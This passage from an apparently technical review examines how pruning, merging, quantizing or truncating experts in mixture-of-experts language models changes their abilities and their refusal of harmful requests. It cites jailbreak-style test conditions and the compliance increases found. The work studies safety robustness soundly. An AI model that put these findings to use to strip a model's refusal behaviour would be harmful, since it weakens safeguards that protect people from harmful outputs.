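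Which experts are deleted depends much more on the subject of the sample than on the particular texts in it. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found that changing the subject altered the set of deleted experts four to nine times as much as drawing a new sample of general text did. Dong and colleagues deleted the experts in DeepSeek-R1 that ranked in the top 128 for one subject and for no other. Deleting the mathematics experts lowered the mathematics score by 9.8 points, deleting the coding experts lowered coding by 6.6, and deleting the science experts lowered science by 11.8. Scores on the other subjects changed by at most 2.3 points, and some rose.

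*Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning*, vLLM's guide to an open-source implementation, warns that experts for topics missing from the sample may look irrelevant and be removed. Its tests used a sample of ordinary chat conversations. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 96.7% on school mathematics before pruning and 96.5% with half its experts deleted. Moonlight-16B dropped from 83.3% to 66.4% with a quarter deleted and to 14.1% with half deleted. The guide attributes the difference to Moonlight having fewer experts that duplicate one another's work. A mismatch between chat and mathematics could also explain it, and one sample and one test aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

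The obvious remedy is to add harmful requests, with the model's own refusals, to the sample. A few dozen could be enough to find the experts the model uses most when refusing, if refusal behaves like a subject such as coding. When Dong and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts on coding problems, five problems were enough to identify over 90% of the top 128 experts in each layer, and 25 were enough to identify 99%.

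Refusals are short, though. A model may decline in 50 tokens and spend 5,000 on a mathematics problem, so with an equal number of each, refusals would make up about 1% of the answer tokens and have little effect on a summed score. Dong and colleagues handle several subjects by dividing each subject's scores by that subject's total before adding them, which would give refusals the same influence as mathematics. With half the experts deleted, however, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 61.5% accuracy when pruned for all subjects together, compared with 66.6% when pruned separately for each.

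### What a deletion does to a token

All these scores stand in for the quantity an engineer would like to know, which is how much a layer's output changes when an expert disappears. Liu and colleagues separate that change into three parts. Suppose the router would have selected expert $j$ for a token. Its contribution vanishes, the other selected experts get new gate weights $w'_i$, and a replacement $r$, the next expert in the router's ranking, enters with weight $w'_r$. The difference between the old and new outputs is

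$$y - y' = w_j f_j \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j}(w_i - w'_i)\,f_i \;-\; w'_r f_r ,$$

where the sum covers the experts selected both before and after the deletion.

Ali and colleagues give a numerical example. A router gives four experts the scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and selects the top two. After renormalization, their gate weights are 0.57 and 0.43. Deleting the first expert raises the second's weight from 0.43 to 0.60 and brings in the third, which previously contributed nothing to the token's output, at 0.40.

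Computing all three parts for every possible deletion takes extra work, so the usual scores keep only the first, $w_j f_j$. Liu and colleagues compared this shortcut with the full calculation on web text in four models. The two methods' choices of experts to delete mostly overlapped by about 95%, and by at least about 85% in every comparison. Lasby and colleagues justify the shortcut by showing that the error from replacing expert $j$ with expert $r$ is at most $w_j(\lVert f_j\rVert + \lVert f_r\rVert)$, so deleting experts with a small $w_j\lVert f_j\rVert$ keeps the error low.

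Choosing experts to delete by output size alone can still remove the wrong one, as Song and Zheng (2026) show with a simple proof in *RAZOR*. Suppose three equally weighted experts output 8, 3 and 10, so the layer outputs their average, 7. Deleting the 3, the smallest output, moves the average to 9, a larger shift than deleting either of the others would cause. Deleting the 8 moves it only to 6.5. If the third expert outputs −10 instead, the sizes are unchanged, but deleting the 3 now shifts the average least. A score that uses only gate weights and output sizes can't distinguish the two cases.

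What matters is whether the rest of the layer can replace the missing expert. For a router that renormalizes, Song and Zheng derive the exact change from one deletion:

$$\lVert y - y'\rVert = \frac{\lVert w_j(f_j - y) - w_r(f_r - y)\rVert}{1 - w_j + w_r}.$$

Here $w_r$ is the replacement's score on the same scale as the original gate weights (0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, in the example above). The term $w_j(f_j - y)$ measures how far the deleted expert pulls the output away from the layer's average, and the other term does the same for the replacement. If both pull equally far in the same direction, the terms cancel and the deletion doesn't change that layer's output. A refusal-linked expert would be safe to delete if the next expert in the ranking also pushed towards refusal, but not if it pushed towards an answer.

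RAZOR scores each expert by how much deleting it changes the output, using the root mean square over the tokens that reach it. This gives rare, large changes more weight than an ordinary average would. If deleting an expert changes the output by 0.1 on 95 tokens and by 0.9 on five, the ordinary average is 0.14 and the root mean square is 0.22. RAZOR should therefore be more likely to keep experts that matter on only a few tokens, as long as the sample includes those tokens.

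With half the experts deleted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 58.7% over nine tests under RAZOR and 55.7% under REAP, compared with 61.6% for the full model. GLM-4.7-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 40.1% under RAZOR and 34.5% under REAP, compared with 44.8% for the full model. But the more exact calculation didn't help consistently. When Song and Zheng added the reweighting of the surviving experts to a simpler version of the score, the gap between the pruned Qwen model's predictions and the original's grew by 7.1% with a quarter of the experts deleted and by 11.8% with half deleted.

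One reason is that the formula describes a single deletion, whereas pruning removes dozens of experts per layer at once, possibly including the expected replacement. Errors in early layers also change what later layers receive. Test scores can hide some of the damage. On coding problems, the RAZOR version of the Qwen model with half its experts hit the length limit in 25.8% of its answers, versus 16.0% for the original. Song and Zheng warn that pruning can alter safety-related responses even when task scores hold up, and recommend testing those responses separately. Their calibration data contained no safety prompts.

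### The scale of the survivors' weights

In models that don't renormalize, the fourth step of pruning, deleting rows of the router, also increases the weights of the remaining experts. In the example with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, such a model uses 0.4 and 0.3 directly, for a gate mass of 0.70. If the engineer deletes the first expert but keeps its router row, the model uses the next two experts at their original scores, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gate mass falls to 0.50. If the engineer also deletes the row, the softmax spreads the missing probability over the remaining experts, so the same two experts get weights of 0.50 and 0.33 and the gate mass rises to 0.83.

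Ali and colleagues compared rescaling the remaining experts' router weights with leaving them unscaled, deleting the same experts each time. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which don't renormalize these weights, rescaling lowered average accuracy over nine tests by 0.8 to 8.5 points. In Moonlight and IBM's Granite, which were trained with renormalization, rescaling was better by 1.7 and 2.1 points when half the experts were deleted. At that level of pruning, all four models did better with the scale their router had used in training. Keeping that scale in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite requires storing the router rows for deleted experts.

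These losses come from scale, since the surviving experts were the same in each comparison. Lowering gate mass alone raises harmful compliance in some models, so it could also explain part of any change in refusal after pruning. The standard procedure raises gate mass instead, and its effect on refusal could differ.

Ali and colleagues also tested other ways to replace a deleted expert. One gives the deleted expert's gate weight to the surviving expert with the most similar parameters. In all four models, this scored 1.2 to 6.1 points lower than letting the router use its next choice. Another substitutes a constant, the deleted expert's average output on the calibration data. With a quarter of the experts replaced this way, the three models tested kept 92 to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions but only 5 to 65% on school mathematics and 0 to 17% on coding. The constant doesn't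 vary with the token, so a refusal-linked expert replaced by its average would have the same effect on every request sent to it.

### Retraining only the router

The router was trained with all the experts present. After pruning, the same router selects from the remaining experts, using representations that earlier layers have already distorted. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (Hyeon and Do, 2026) compared the eight experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B selected for each token before and after compression. The overlap shrank in deeper layers under both pruning and merging.

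The proposed remedy, router knowledge distillation, retrains the router without changing the experts. The original and compressed models process the same text, and training adjusts the router to bring the compressed model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. The router makes up about 0.04% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's parameters, and the training took about two hours.

Hyeon and Do tried six compression methods, including two that shrink the experts without reducing their number. They used a retention rate of 62.5% throughout, which for pruning means keeping 80 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 128 experts. With every method, retraining the router raised most of Qwen3's test scores. The gains were small in Mixtral, whose router has only 28 possible pairs of experts, compared with about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight in the full Qwen3 model. Retraining did not restore scores that had fallen to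 near zero, presumably because better routing can't replace what the deleted experts computed.

The training text was again C4. The original model's probabilities on web pages provide little information about how it would begin a reply to a harmful request, so this procedure may leave refusal as it was after pruning. It could also change refusal, since training can alter the router's behavior on harmful requests in any way that improves predictions on web text. Hyeon and Do did not test a simple extension, which would be to use harmful requests and the original model's refusals as training text.

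### How merging works

Merging is meant to keep something of every expert. *Retraining-Free Merging of Sparse MoE via Hierarchical Clustering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HC-SMoE, a widely tested merging method. It works as follows for each layer.

1. Run every expert on every calibration token, including tokens the router would have sent elsewhere, and average each expert's output vectors.
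2. Treat each expert as a group of one. Join the two groups whose experts are closest, measured by the average distance between their mean outputs, and repeat until the target number of groups remains.
3. Replace each group with one expert whose weights are the average of its members' weights, with more influence for members that the router uses more often.
4. Leave the router unchanged, and send any token meant for a member of a group to the merged expert.

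Because the grouping doesn't depend on which experts the router prefers, it depends less on the sample than pruning scores do. But it can miss differences that appear on only a few tokens. If two experts behave identically except on harmful requests, and these make up five of 1,000 tokens, their mean outputs differ by only 0.5% of the average gap on those five tokens, so the method will treat them as near duplicates. Weighting by use would also favour the busier expert. If D from the earlier example were merged with A, the result would be 500 parts A to 5 parts D.

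*REAM* (Jha, Hashemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lies between pruning and merging. It scores the experts with REAP's formula and keeps the highest-scoring ones as centres. Starting with the highest-scoring centre, each absorbs up to a fixed number of the most similar low-scoring experts, until none are left. Similarity depends on both the router's scores and the experts' weighted outputs. Before averaging, the method reorders the neurons in each absorbed expert to match the centre's, because two experts can compute similar things with their neurons in a different order. It then recomputes the merged layer's outputs before moving to the next layer.

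REAM leaves most experts unchanged. Reducing 128 experts to 96 means absorbing 32. If each centre can absorb 16, the two highest-scoring centres absorb all 32 and the other 94 experts stay the same. REAM also deletes the absorbed experts' rows from the router, as pruning does. A token that would have gone to an absorbed expert goes to the router's next choice, which may not be the centre that absorbed that expert. If a refusal-linked expert scored low, a trace of it would remain in the weights of a high-scoring expert, but the router might not send harmful requests to that expert.

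### Why a merged expert loses information

In the original model, the router can mix two experts differently for each token. Suppose it selects both, with gate weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Write $s = w_1 + w_2$ for their total weight and $r = w_1/s$ for the first expert's share. Together they contribute

$$w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 = s\,[\,r f_1 + (1-r) f_2\,].$$

Merging replaces them with one expert. As a simplification, treat its output as a fixed blend, $a f_1 + (1-a) f_2$, which receives the total weight $s$. Subtracting the new contribution from the old one leaves an error of

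$$s\,(r - a)\,(f_1 - f_2).$$

The share $r$ changes from token to token, but $a$ is fixed. Lasby and colleagues show that the best value of $a$ is roughly the average of $r$, and that the average squared error is approximately the product of the average of $s^2$, the variance of $r$, and the average squared distance between the two experts' outputs. The error disappears only if the router always mixes the pair in the same proportion or the two experts produce the same output. The same formula applies when the router selects only one of the pair, with $r$ equal to 1 or 0.

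Suppose the first expert outputs +1, which pushes the model towards refusal, and the second outputs −1, which pushes it towards compliance. The router gives the first expert 0.9 of the weight on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones.

| | Harmful request ($r = 0.9$) | Harmless request ($r = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original contribution | $+0.8s$ | $-0.8s$ |
| Merged, $a = 0.5$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Error | $+0.8s$ | $-0.8s$ |
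| Merged, $a = 0.108$ | $-0.784s$ | $-0.784s$ |
| Error | $+1.584s$ | $-0.016s$ |

An equal blend cancels the two experts out, so this part of the model no longer distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. The second blend is best for a sample in which 1% of tokens come from harmful requests, because the average share is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. Its average squared error is about 25 times smaller than that of the equal blend because it is almost exactly right on harmless requests, but it pushes towards compliance on harmful ones.

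Pruning wouldn't necessarily do better here. If an engineer deleted the refusal expert and the compliance expert took over the whole weight, the contribution on harmful requests would be $-s$, slightly worse than the blend. Deleting the compliance expert instead would give $+s$, which preserves the refusal but also pushes harmless requests towards refusal. Pruning has the advantage of causing no direct error on tokens that never used the deleted expert, whereas merging changes the result for every token that used either expert in the pair. Lasby and colleagues expect pruning to be better in models with many small experts, where the router's mixtures vary more and each expert carries less weight, but they don't claim that it is always better in theory.

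Real merging averages the experts' weights, which differs from averaging their outputs because each expert contains a nonlinear step. Averaging weights usually works for pairs such as a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, but Lasby and colleagues found that experts in the same layer had weights much further apart than those of such a pair. The fixed-blend formula may therefore understate the damage from merging.

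### Pruning and merging compared

Chen and colleagues evaluated HC-SMoE on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, where it beat the pruning methods they compared it with. Lasby and colleagues repeated the comparison on text-generation tasks. The table gives their results with the number of experts halved. M-SMoE, an older merging method, groups experts by the router's scores.

| Model and method | Coding | Creative writing | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
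|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 55.8 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | 36.4 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 54.2 |
| M-SMoE (merging) | 39.7 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |
| REAP (pruning) | 54.1 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 58.0 | 83.9 | 88.2 | 74.7 |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | 41.9 | 59.3 | 70.0 | 56.4 |
| M-SMoE (merging) | 28.4 | 39.1 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| REAP (pruning) | 51.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 55.4 |

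HC-SMoE still leads on multiple choice in both models, by 3.9 points and 1.0 point. REAP beats both merging methods on coding and mathematics, often by a wide margin. The creative writing results are less clear, since M-SMoE slightly beats REAP in Qwen3 but is the worst method in GLM. The merged models also write more repetitive text.

The coding scores don't establish whether pruning preserves refusal better than merging does, even though a refusal, like code, is written text. Lasby and colleagues also measured how far the compressed models' predictions departed from the original's at each position in an answer. All the compressed models began close to the original, but the merged models drifted away faster as the answer grew longer. If the first few words largely determine whether a model refuses, refusal could survive merging better than a long program does.

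Jha and colleagues reply that Lasby and colleagues' derivation of the merging error assumes a merged expert receives the summed weight of its members, which REAM prevents by deleting the absorbed experts' rows from the router. Blending still changes what a centre computes when it absorbs other experts, but only a few centres do. Jha and colleagues tested REAM with a quarter of the experts removed and averaged the scores from six tests with written answers.

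| Model | Original | REAP | REAM | REAM's lead | Lead without AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.9 | 68.6 | 69.8 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 72.9 | 69.6 | 71.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 72.9 | 70.7 | 72.9 | +2.2 | +0.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 77.1 | 71.9 | 73.9 | +2.0 | +1.1 |

The last column recalculates the averages without AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. Each model solved two or three more of these problems with REAM than with REAP. This difference accounts for about half or more of REAM's lead, and for all of it in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that such small tests add considerable variance. On the remaining tests, REAM looks about as good as REAP or slightly better.

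The calibration data mattered far more than the choice between the two. Jha and colleagues tried ten mixtures of web text, mathematics and code on Qwen3-30B-A3B. REAM's average score ranged from 47.7 with equal parts web text and mathematics to 69.8 with equal parts mathematics and code, while HC-SMoE's stayed between 63.9 and 67.4. Leaving out code brought REAP's coding scores close to zero. For both REAM and REAP, more web text raised multiple-choice scores but lowered scores on written answers. An engineer who tunes the mixture on multiple-choice tests could therefore end up with a model that gives worse written answers.

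## Refusal and bias after experts are deleted or merged

If the calibration sample largely determines which abilities survive, adding safety examples to it should affect how a compressed model handles harmful requests. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues, 2026) varied the proportion of safety data while compressing two MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. The safety data were most likely harmful or sensitive prompts mixed into the calibration sample. This workshop paper is the main direct study of safety after permanent expert compression. Two of its five authors, Lasby and Ioannou, also developed REAP.

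The study groups pruning and merging together as expert compression. It also covers two ways to shrink a model while keeping every expert. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so a four-bit weight can take only 16 values. Weight sparsity sets individual weights to zero.

Expert compression was highly sensitive to the safety data, and HC-SMoE merging was the least stable method overall. Quantization was generally steadier but still changed the models' behaviour, and weight sparsity sometimes shifted scores substantially. The abstract doesn't give the sizes of these effects. The results also concern fairness and safety broadly, so a change in a safety score isn't necessarily a change in refusal.

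### Why a little safety data could matter so much

Pruning either keeps an expert or deletes it entirely. In the earlier four-expert example, two harmful tokens were enough to reverse REAP's choice of which expert to delete. A slightly different share of safety data could leave most experts' ranks unchanged but still swap the few near the cutoff. If one of those few mattered for refusal, the model's refusal behavior would change noticeably.

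Merging can also change abruptly when the calibration data change slightly. Suppose three equally used experts have mean outputs of 0, 1.0 and 2.1 on the calibration sample, and an engineer wants to reduce them to two. HC-SMoE merges the closest pair, 0 and 1.0, into an expert that outputs roughly 0.5. If extra safety data raise the middle expert's mean from 1.0 to 1.1, it is now closest to the third expert, and merging those two gives an output of about 1.6. The 0.1 shift in one mean changes the output for the middle expert's tokens by 1.1. A different early merge can also change later groupings.

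HC-SMoE's instability is still surprising, because its general scores were the steadiest when Jha and colleagues varied the mixture of web text, mathematics and code. Fairness and safety may therefore be more fragile than general ability under merging. But Jha and colleagues didn't vary safety data, and HC-SMoE can badly damage free-form writing, as Qwen3-30B-A3B's near-zero creative writing score showed. When text breaks down that much, safety and bias scores could become erratic for reasons unrelated to safety or bias.

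### Quantization as a comparison

Researchers first studied these effects in dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues used pruning to test how easily safety training breaks. Hong, Duan and colleagues examined the trustworthiness of compressed models in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that pruning and quantization change how dense models respond to jailbreaks.

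More recent work on quantization gives mixed results. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that simple quantization can amplify bias and weaken safety training. Storing the weights that most affect fairness and safety at higher precision reduced the damage significantly. This is similar to exempting refusal-linked experts from deletion. The Tech Policy Press commentary *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* attributes the problem to calibration data, which engineers choose to preserve capability and which contain no information about bias.

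Quantization reduced harmful compliance in at least one MoE model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the official four-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE answered harmful requests at a rate 8.5 percentage points lower than the original. Yet quantization had reduced the model's accuracy more than running three experts per token instead of four did, so a loss of general ability doesn't necessarily weaken refusal. The result is also a useful comparison for expert pruning because the quantized model was degraded but kept all its experts.

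### Better scores, different answers

In tests by Szentmiklossy and colleagues, some of the more heavily pruned models looked less erratic on certain fairness benchmarks. However, the heavily pruned models' text had drifted further from what the original model wrote for the same prompts.

This can happen when changes in opposite directions cancel. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, which covers 50 quantized models and 13 benchmarks, reports that up to 21% of individual responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall scores stayed the same. For example, if 105 of 1,000 answers become biased and another 105 stop being biased, the bias score doesn't change. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones.

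Damage to a model can also make it look unbiased. On paired-sentence tests like the one Lee and Choi used, an unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence about half the time, but so will a model that can no longer tell the sentences apart. Heavy pruning could therefore move the score towards the ideal 50% by making the model's preferences random. Damage can similarly improve scores on refusal tests.

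Comparing answers prompt by prompt exposes both problems, but it also requires measuring how much the original model's answers vary between runs. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models, small numerical differences in how graphics processors handle batches changed some answers. Under a jailbreak that forbids refusals, 17 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 472 responses turned from safe to harmful and 19 from harmful to safe. These changes affected 7.6% of the responses but shifted the overall harmful rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Only eight of Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses switched. If a compressed model changes 8% of its answers, compression may therefore have caused most of those changes or almost none, depending on how much the original model's answers vary between runs.

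The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. If compression had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, so a split of 17 to 19 is unremarkable. With 36 flips, the split would have to be at least 25 to 11 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An even split still matters to users, because the compressed model answers different harmful requests than the original did.

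### When engineers combine compression methods

Engineers often prune a model and then quantize it. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Benazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MoE-XBench, which measures the effects of pruning, quantization and compression of the key-value cache (the model's stored record of the text so far), separately and together. It covers ten MoE models with 30 to 235 billion parameters. The table gives the paper's scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a quarter of the experts removed in the REAP and REAM versions.

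| Test | Original | Four-bit | REAP | REAM | REAP and four-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 83.6 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 82.3 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 84.7 | 84.5 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 42.9 | 42.5 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 43.1 |
| Instruction-following | 81.7 | 82.6 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 74.3 |
| Coding | 93.9 | 92.7 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 81.7 |
| Tool use | 88.8 | 89.1 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.1 |
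| Long documents | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Average | 81.4 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 76.1 |

Quantization reduced the model from 61.1 to 18.6 gigabytes and barely lowered its average score. Pruning reduced it only to 44.0 gigabytes and lowered the average score by 4.3 points. Across the ten models, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.7 to 13% under four-bit quantization and by 29 to 138% under pruning. In every model, the increase from pruning was at least ten times the increase from quantization.

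Benazir and colleagues conclude that expert pruning is the main source of quality loss, and their REAM results extend this to merging. Their explanation is that pruning and merging change the experts' capacity and specialization, while quantization keeps the model's structure and only lowers its precision. The ranking holds for moderate quantization, but quantization to around one bit per weight also caused severe losses.

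Pruning can make a model less tolerant of quantization, so the losses from the two don't simply add up. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, four-bit quantization left perplexity unchanged when all the experts were present, but raised it by 0.13 with 20% of the experts deleted and by 0.40 with half deleted. These increases are small compared with those from pruning, which raised perplexity from 6.82 to 8.67 at 20% and to 15.81 at half. Separate refusal tests on a pruned model and a quantized model wouldn't establish how a model with both changes behaves.

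None of MoE-XBench's seven tests covers refusal, bias or toxicity, so its finding that pruning does the most damage applies only to general ability. The finding agrees with the ranking by Szentmiklossy and colleagues, in which expert compression was also less stable than quantization. Safety scores may therefore shift more under pruning simply because all scores do.

### Published checkpoints

Many users download a checkpoint, a saved set of weights, that someone else has already pruned, rather than prune a model themselves. Nine of the ten pruned checkpoints that Benazir and colleagues list come from Cerebras, the chip company whose researchers led the work on REAP, or from a Samsung laboratory. The nine include versions of Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.

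Few refusal tests of pruned or merged checkpoints have been published. Lasby and colleagues' tests of their compressed models measured general ability. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, reviewing earlier research in November 2026, cite only one paper, by Szentmiklossy and colleagues, on safety losses from permanent MoE compression. Someone choosing between two pruned checkpoints can compare their coding scores but is unlikely to find a harmful compliance rate for either.

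The missing tests would take little computing time. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that one test, which presents each of 472 harmful requests in three ways for a total of 1,416 prompts, takes minutes to run and judge on a single graphics processor. Larger models would need more hardware but could be tested with the same prompts.

A single benchmark might not be enough, however. When Benazir and colleagues deleted 30% of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using different calibration data, two tests of writing short programs gave opposite verdicts:

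| Calibration data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| REAP's standard mixture | 71.3% | 14.8% |
| Web text | 28.1% | 52.4% |
| Code | 66.5% | 51.6% |
| Mathematics | 72.0% | 26.4% |

Web text was by far the worst choice on HumanEval but the best on MBPP. The tests' different formats may explain this better than a real difference in programming skill. Refusal scores could be just as inconsistent between plain requests and jailbreaks, or between requests about weapons and requests about fraud.

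### Selective damage or instability

On present evidence, pruning and merging make safety behaviour unstable, but researchers have not shown that they damage it selectively. Szentmiklossy and colleagues give good reason to expect that compressed models will behave differently from the original, and that the result will depend on the safety data. To show selective damage, researchers would also need to compare safety behaviour with general ability in the same compressed models, or compare the results with those of random deletions.

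The MoE-XBench scores illustrate how hard it is to compare refusal with general ability. Under REAM, Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 3.0 points in school mathematics and lost 20.7 in coding. If its refusal rate had fallen by ten points, refusal would look unusually fragile compared with mathematics but fairly robust compared with coding. To show convincingly that refusal is unusually fragile, a study would need to find that it falls more than performance on most written tasks, including the ones that pruning harms most. The result would also need to hold in several models, since REAP lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the same seven tests by only 0.7 points.

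Random deletion is harder to use as a control here than in experiments that switch off a dozen experts, because deleting a quarter or half of the experts at random can ruin a model, as it did in the DeepSeek-R1 experiments by Dong and colleagues. A ruined model gives few harmful answers, so a REAP model would look dangerous by comparison merely because it can still write. A fairer control would delete fewer experts at random, until the two models scored similarly on written tasks, and then compare how often they comply with harmful requests.

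Comparing a REAP model with one randomly pruned version isn't enough to show that the choice of experts affects refusal. If the choice made no difference, the REAP model would still have a one-in-eleven chance of being less safe than all ten of ten randomly pruned versions. With 19 such versions, the chance falls to one in twenty.

An experimenter would also need to repeat calibration to separate the effect of safety data from chance, because two samples with the same proportion of safety data can contain different requests and lead to different deletions. The experimenter could draw several samples at each proportion and compare how much refusal varies within a proportion to how much it differs between proportions. If refusal varied as much between two samples with 5% safety data as it did between 0% and 5%, the proportion itself would account for little of the difference. If refusal improved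 steadily as the proportion rose while general ability stayed the same, the loss of refusal would come largely from deleting the wrong experts, and better calibration data could prevent much of it.

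## Refusal when fewer experts run for each token

Unlike pruning, active-expert reduction is easy to undo, because an operator can turn it on or off with a single setting in vLLM, a common program for running language models. Researchers can also run fewer experts at only one position in the text, which helps them find where refusal fails.

### Truncation, skipping and top-p routing

The simplest method, top-k truncation, lowers $k$ for every token, so a model that normally selects four experts might run only the three with the highest scores. Threshold skipping drops any expert whose gate weight is below a fixed fraction of the token's largest gate weight, so the number of experts can vary. Top-p routing takes experts in order of weight and stops once their combined weight reaches a target, $p$. The table shows the result of each method for three made-up tokens in a model that selects four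 experts, using the fraction (0.41) and target (0.22) that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used for Qwen1.5-MoE.

| Gate weights | Truncation to three | Threshold skipping | Top-p routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 3 experts | 1 expert | 1 expert |
| 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 3 experts | 3 experts | 2 experts |
| 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 | 3 experts | 4 experts | 3 experts |

All of these methods drop a token's lowest-ranked experts. Pruning instead removes the same experts for every token, including tokens for which the router would have ranked them first. An expert that is linked to refusal and scores highly on harmful requests would therefore still run on those requests under these methods, but pruning might remove it.

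Truncation leaves an expert's place empty, while deletion brings in a replacement, and which of these does more harm depends on the model. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, disabled the same half of a model's experts in several ways and measured perplexity. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity rose from 9.0 to 17.2 with the places left empty and to 45.2 with replacements. In OLMoE, it rose from 10.9 to 799 with empty places and to 233 with replacements. A model's tolerance of pruning is therefore a poor guide to its tolerance of truncation.

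### The accuracy case for two thirds

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, lowered $k$ in nine models and tested them on knowledge, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. With about two thirds of the usual experts running, the models kept 98.8% of their original performance on average. This truncation drops the experts with the smallest weights, so dropping a third of the experts removes less than a third of the layer's weighted output. With the same average number of experts, the best of four more elaborate published rules scored between 0.5 points below and 0.7 points above plain truncation.

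Performance fell steeply when the models ran far fewer experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally runs eight for each token. With three, it kept 73.6% of its score on mathematics and coding, and with two it kept 13.5%. With four, it scored 87.8% on 500 competition problems, compared with 89.6% normally. That 1.8-point loss is much smaller than the 30-point loss that Kim, Soro and Hwang measured on MATH, also with four experts. The two studies used different problems and perhaps different versions of the model, so an operator can't safely use a setting from either one without testing it.

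None of the eleven tests in this study measured refusal. Chen and colleagues ran nine tests on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and its average score fell from 43.6% to 43.2% when it used four experts per token instead of six, a drop small enough to pass most accuracy checks. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is also one of the models in which truncation weakened refusal.

The gain in speed comes from reading fewer expert weights from memory, so it depends on how many requests the processor handles at once. If $b$ tokens each choose $k$ of $E$ experts evenly and independently, the layer has to read on average

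$$E\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{k}{E}\right)^{b}\right]$$

different experts. For Qwen1.5-MoE, with 60 experts and eight requests, lowering $k$ from four to three reduces this number from 25.5 to 20.2. With 128 requests, it goes from 60.0 to 59.9, because so many tokens need nearly every expert anyway. Real routing is less even, as *SlimWise* (2026) points out, so the true numbers are somewhat lower. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that running two thirds of the experts made text generation 15 to 28% faster with eight requests at a time. With 128, it saved at most 3.9% of the generation time in the three models they studied most closely.

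### How often the truncated models complied

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues took their 472 harmful requests from two public collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They used three versions of each request. One was plain, one banned apologies and disclaimers, and one dictated the opening words of the answer. Every model answered each prompt with its usual number of experts and again with about two thirds of that number, always choosing the most probable next token.

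Both versions of a model were given the same prompts, so the researchers could count the answers that changed. For Qwen1.5-MoE under the ban on apologies, 101 answers went from safe to harmful and 14 went from harmful to safe, a net increase of 87 harmful answers, or 18.4% of the 472 requests.

The table gives the change in harmful compliance, as labelled by Llama Guard 3, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant after correction for the study's 21 main tests. The last two models were added to the study later, and their tests are not among the 21.

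| Model | Experts run | Plain request | Apologies forbidden | Opening words dictated | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 0.0 | +18.4* (from 46.6%) | +6.8* | −0.6 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | −0.6 | +9.5* (from 24.2%) | +5.3 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | +3.4* | +6.6* (from 43.6%) | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | +0.8 | +0.8 (from 41.7%) | +6.8* | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 (from 6.6%) | 0.0 | not reported |
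| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 8 | 0.0 | −4.2* (from 10.0%) | −3.6* | −1.8 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | −4.9* | −5.3* (from 86.9%) | −0.6 | −0.8 |
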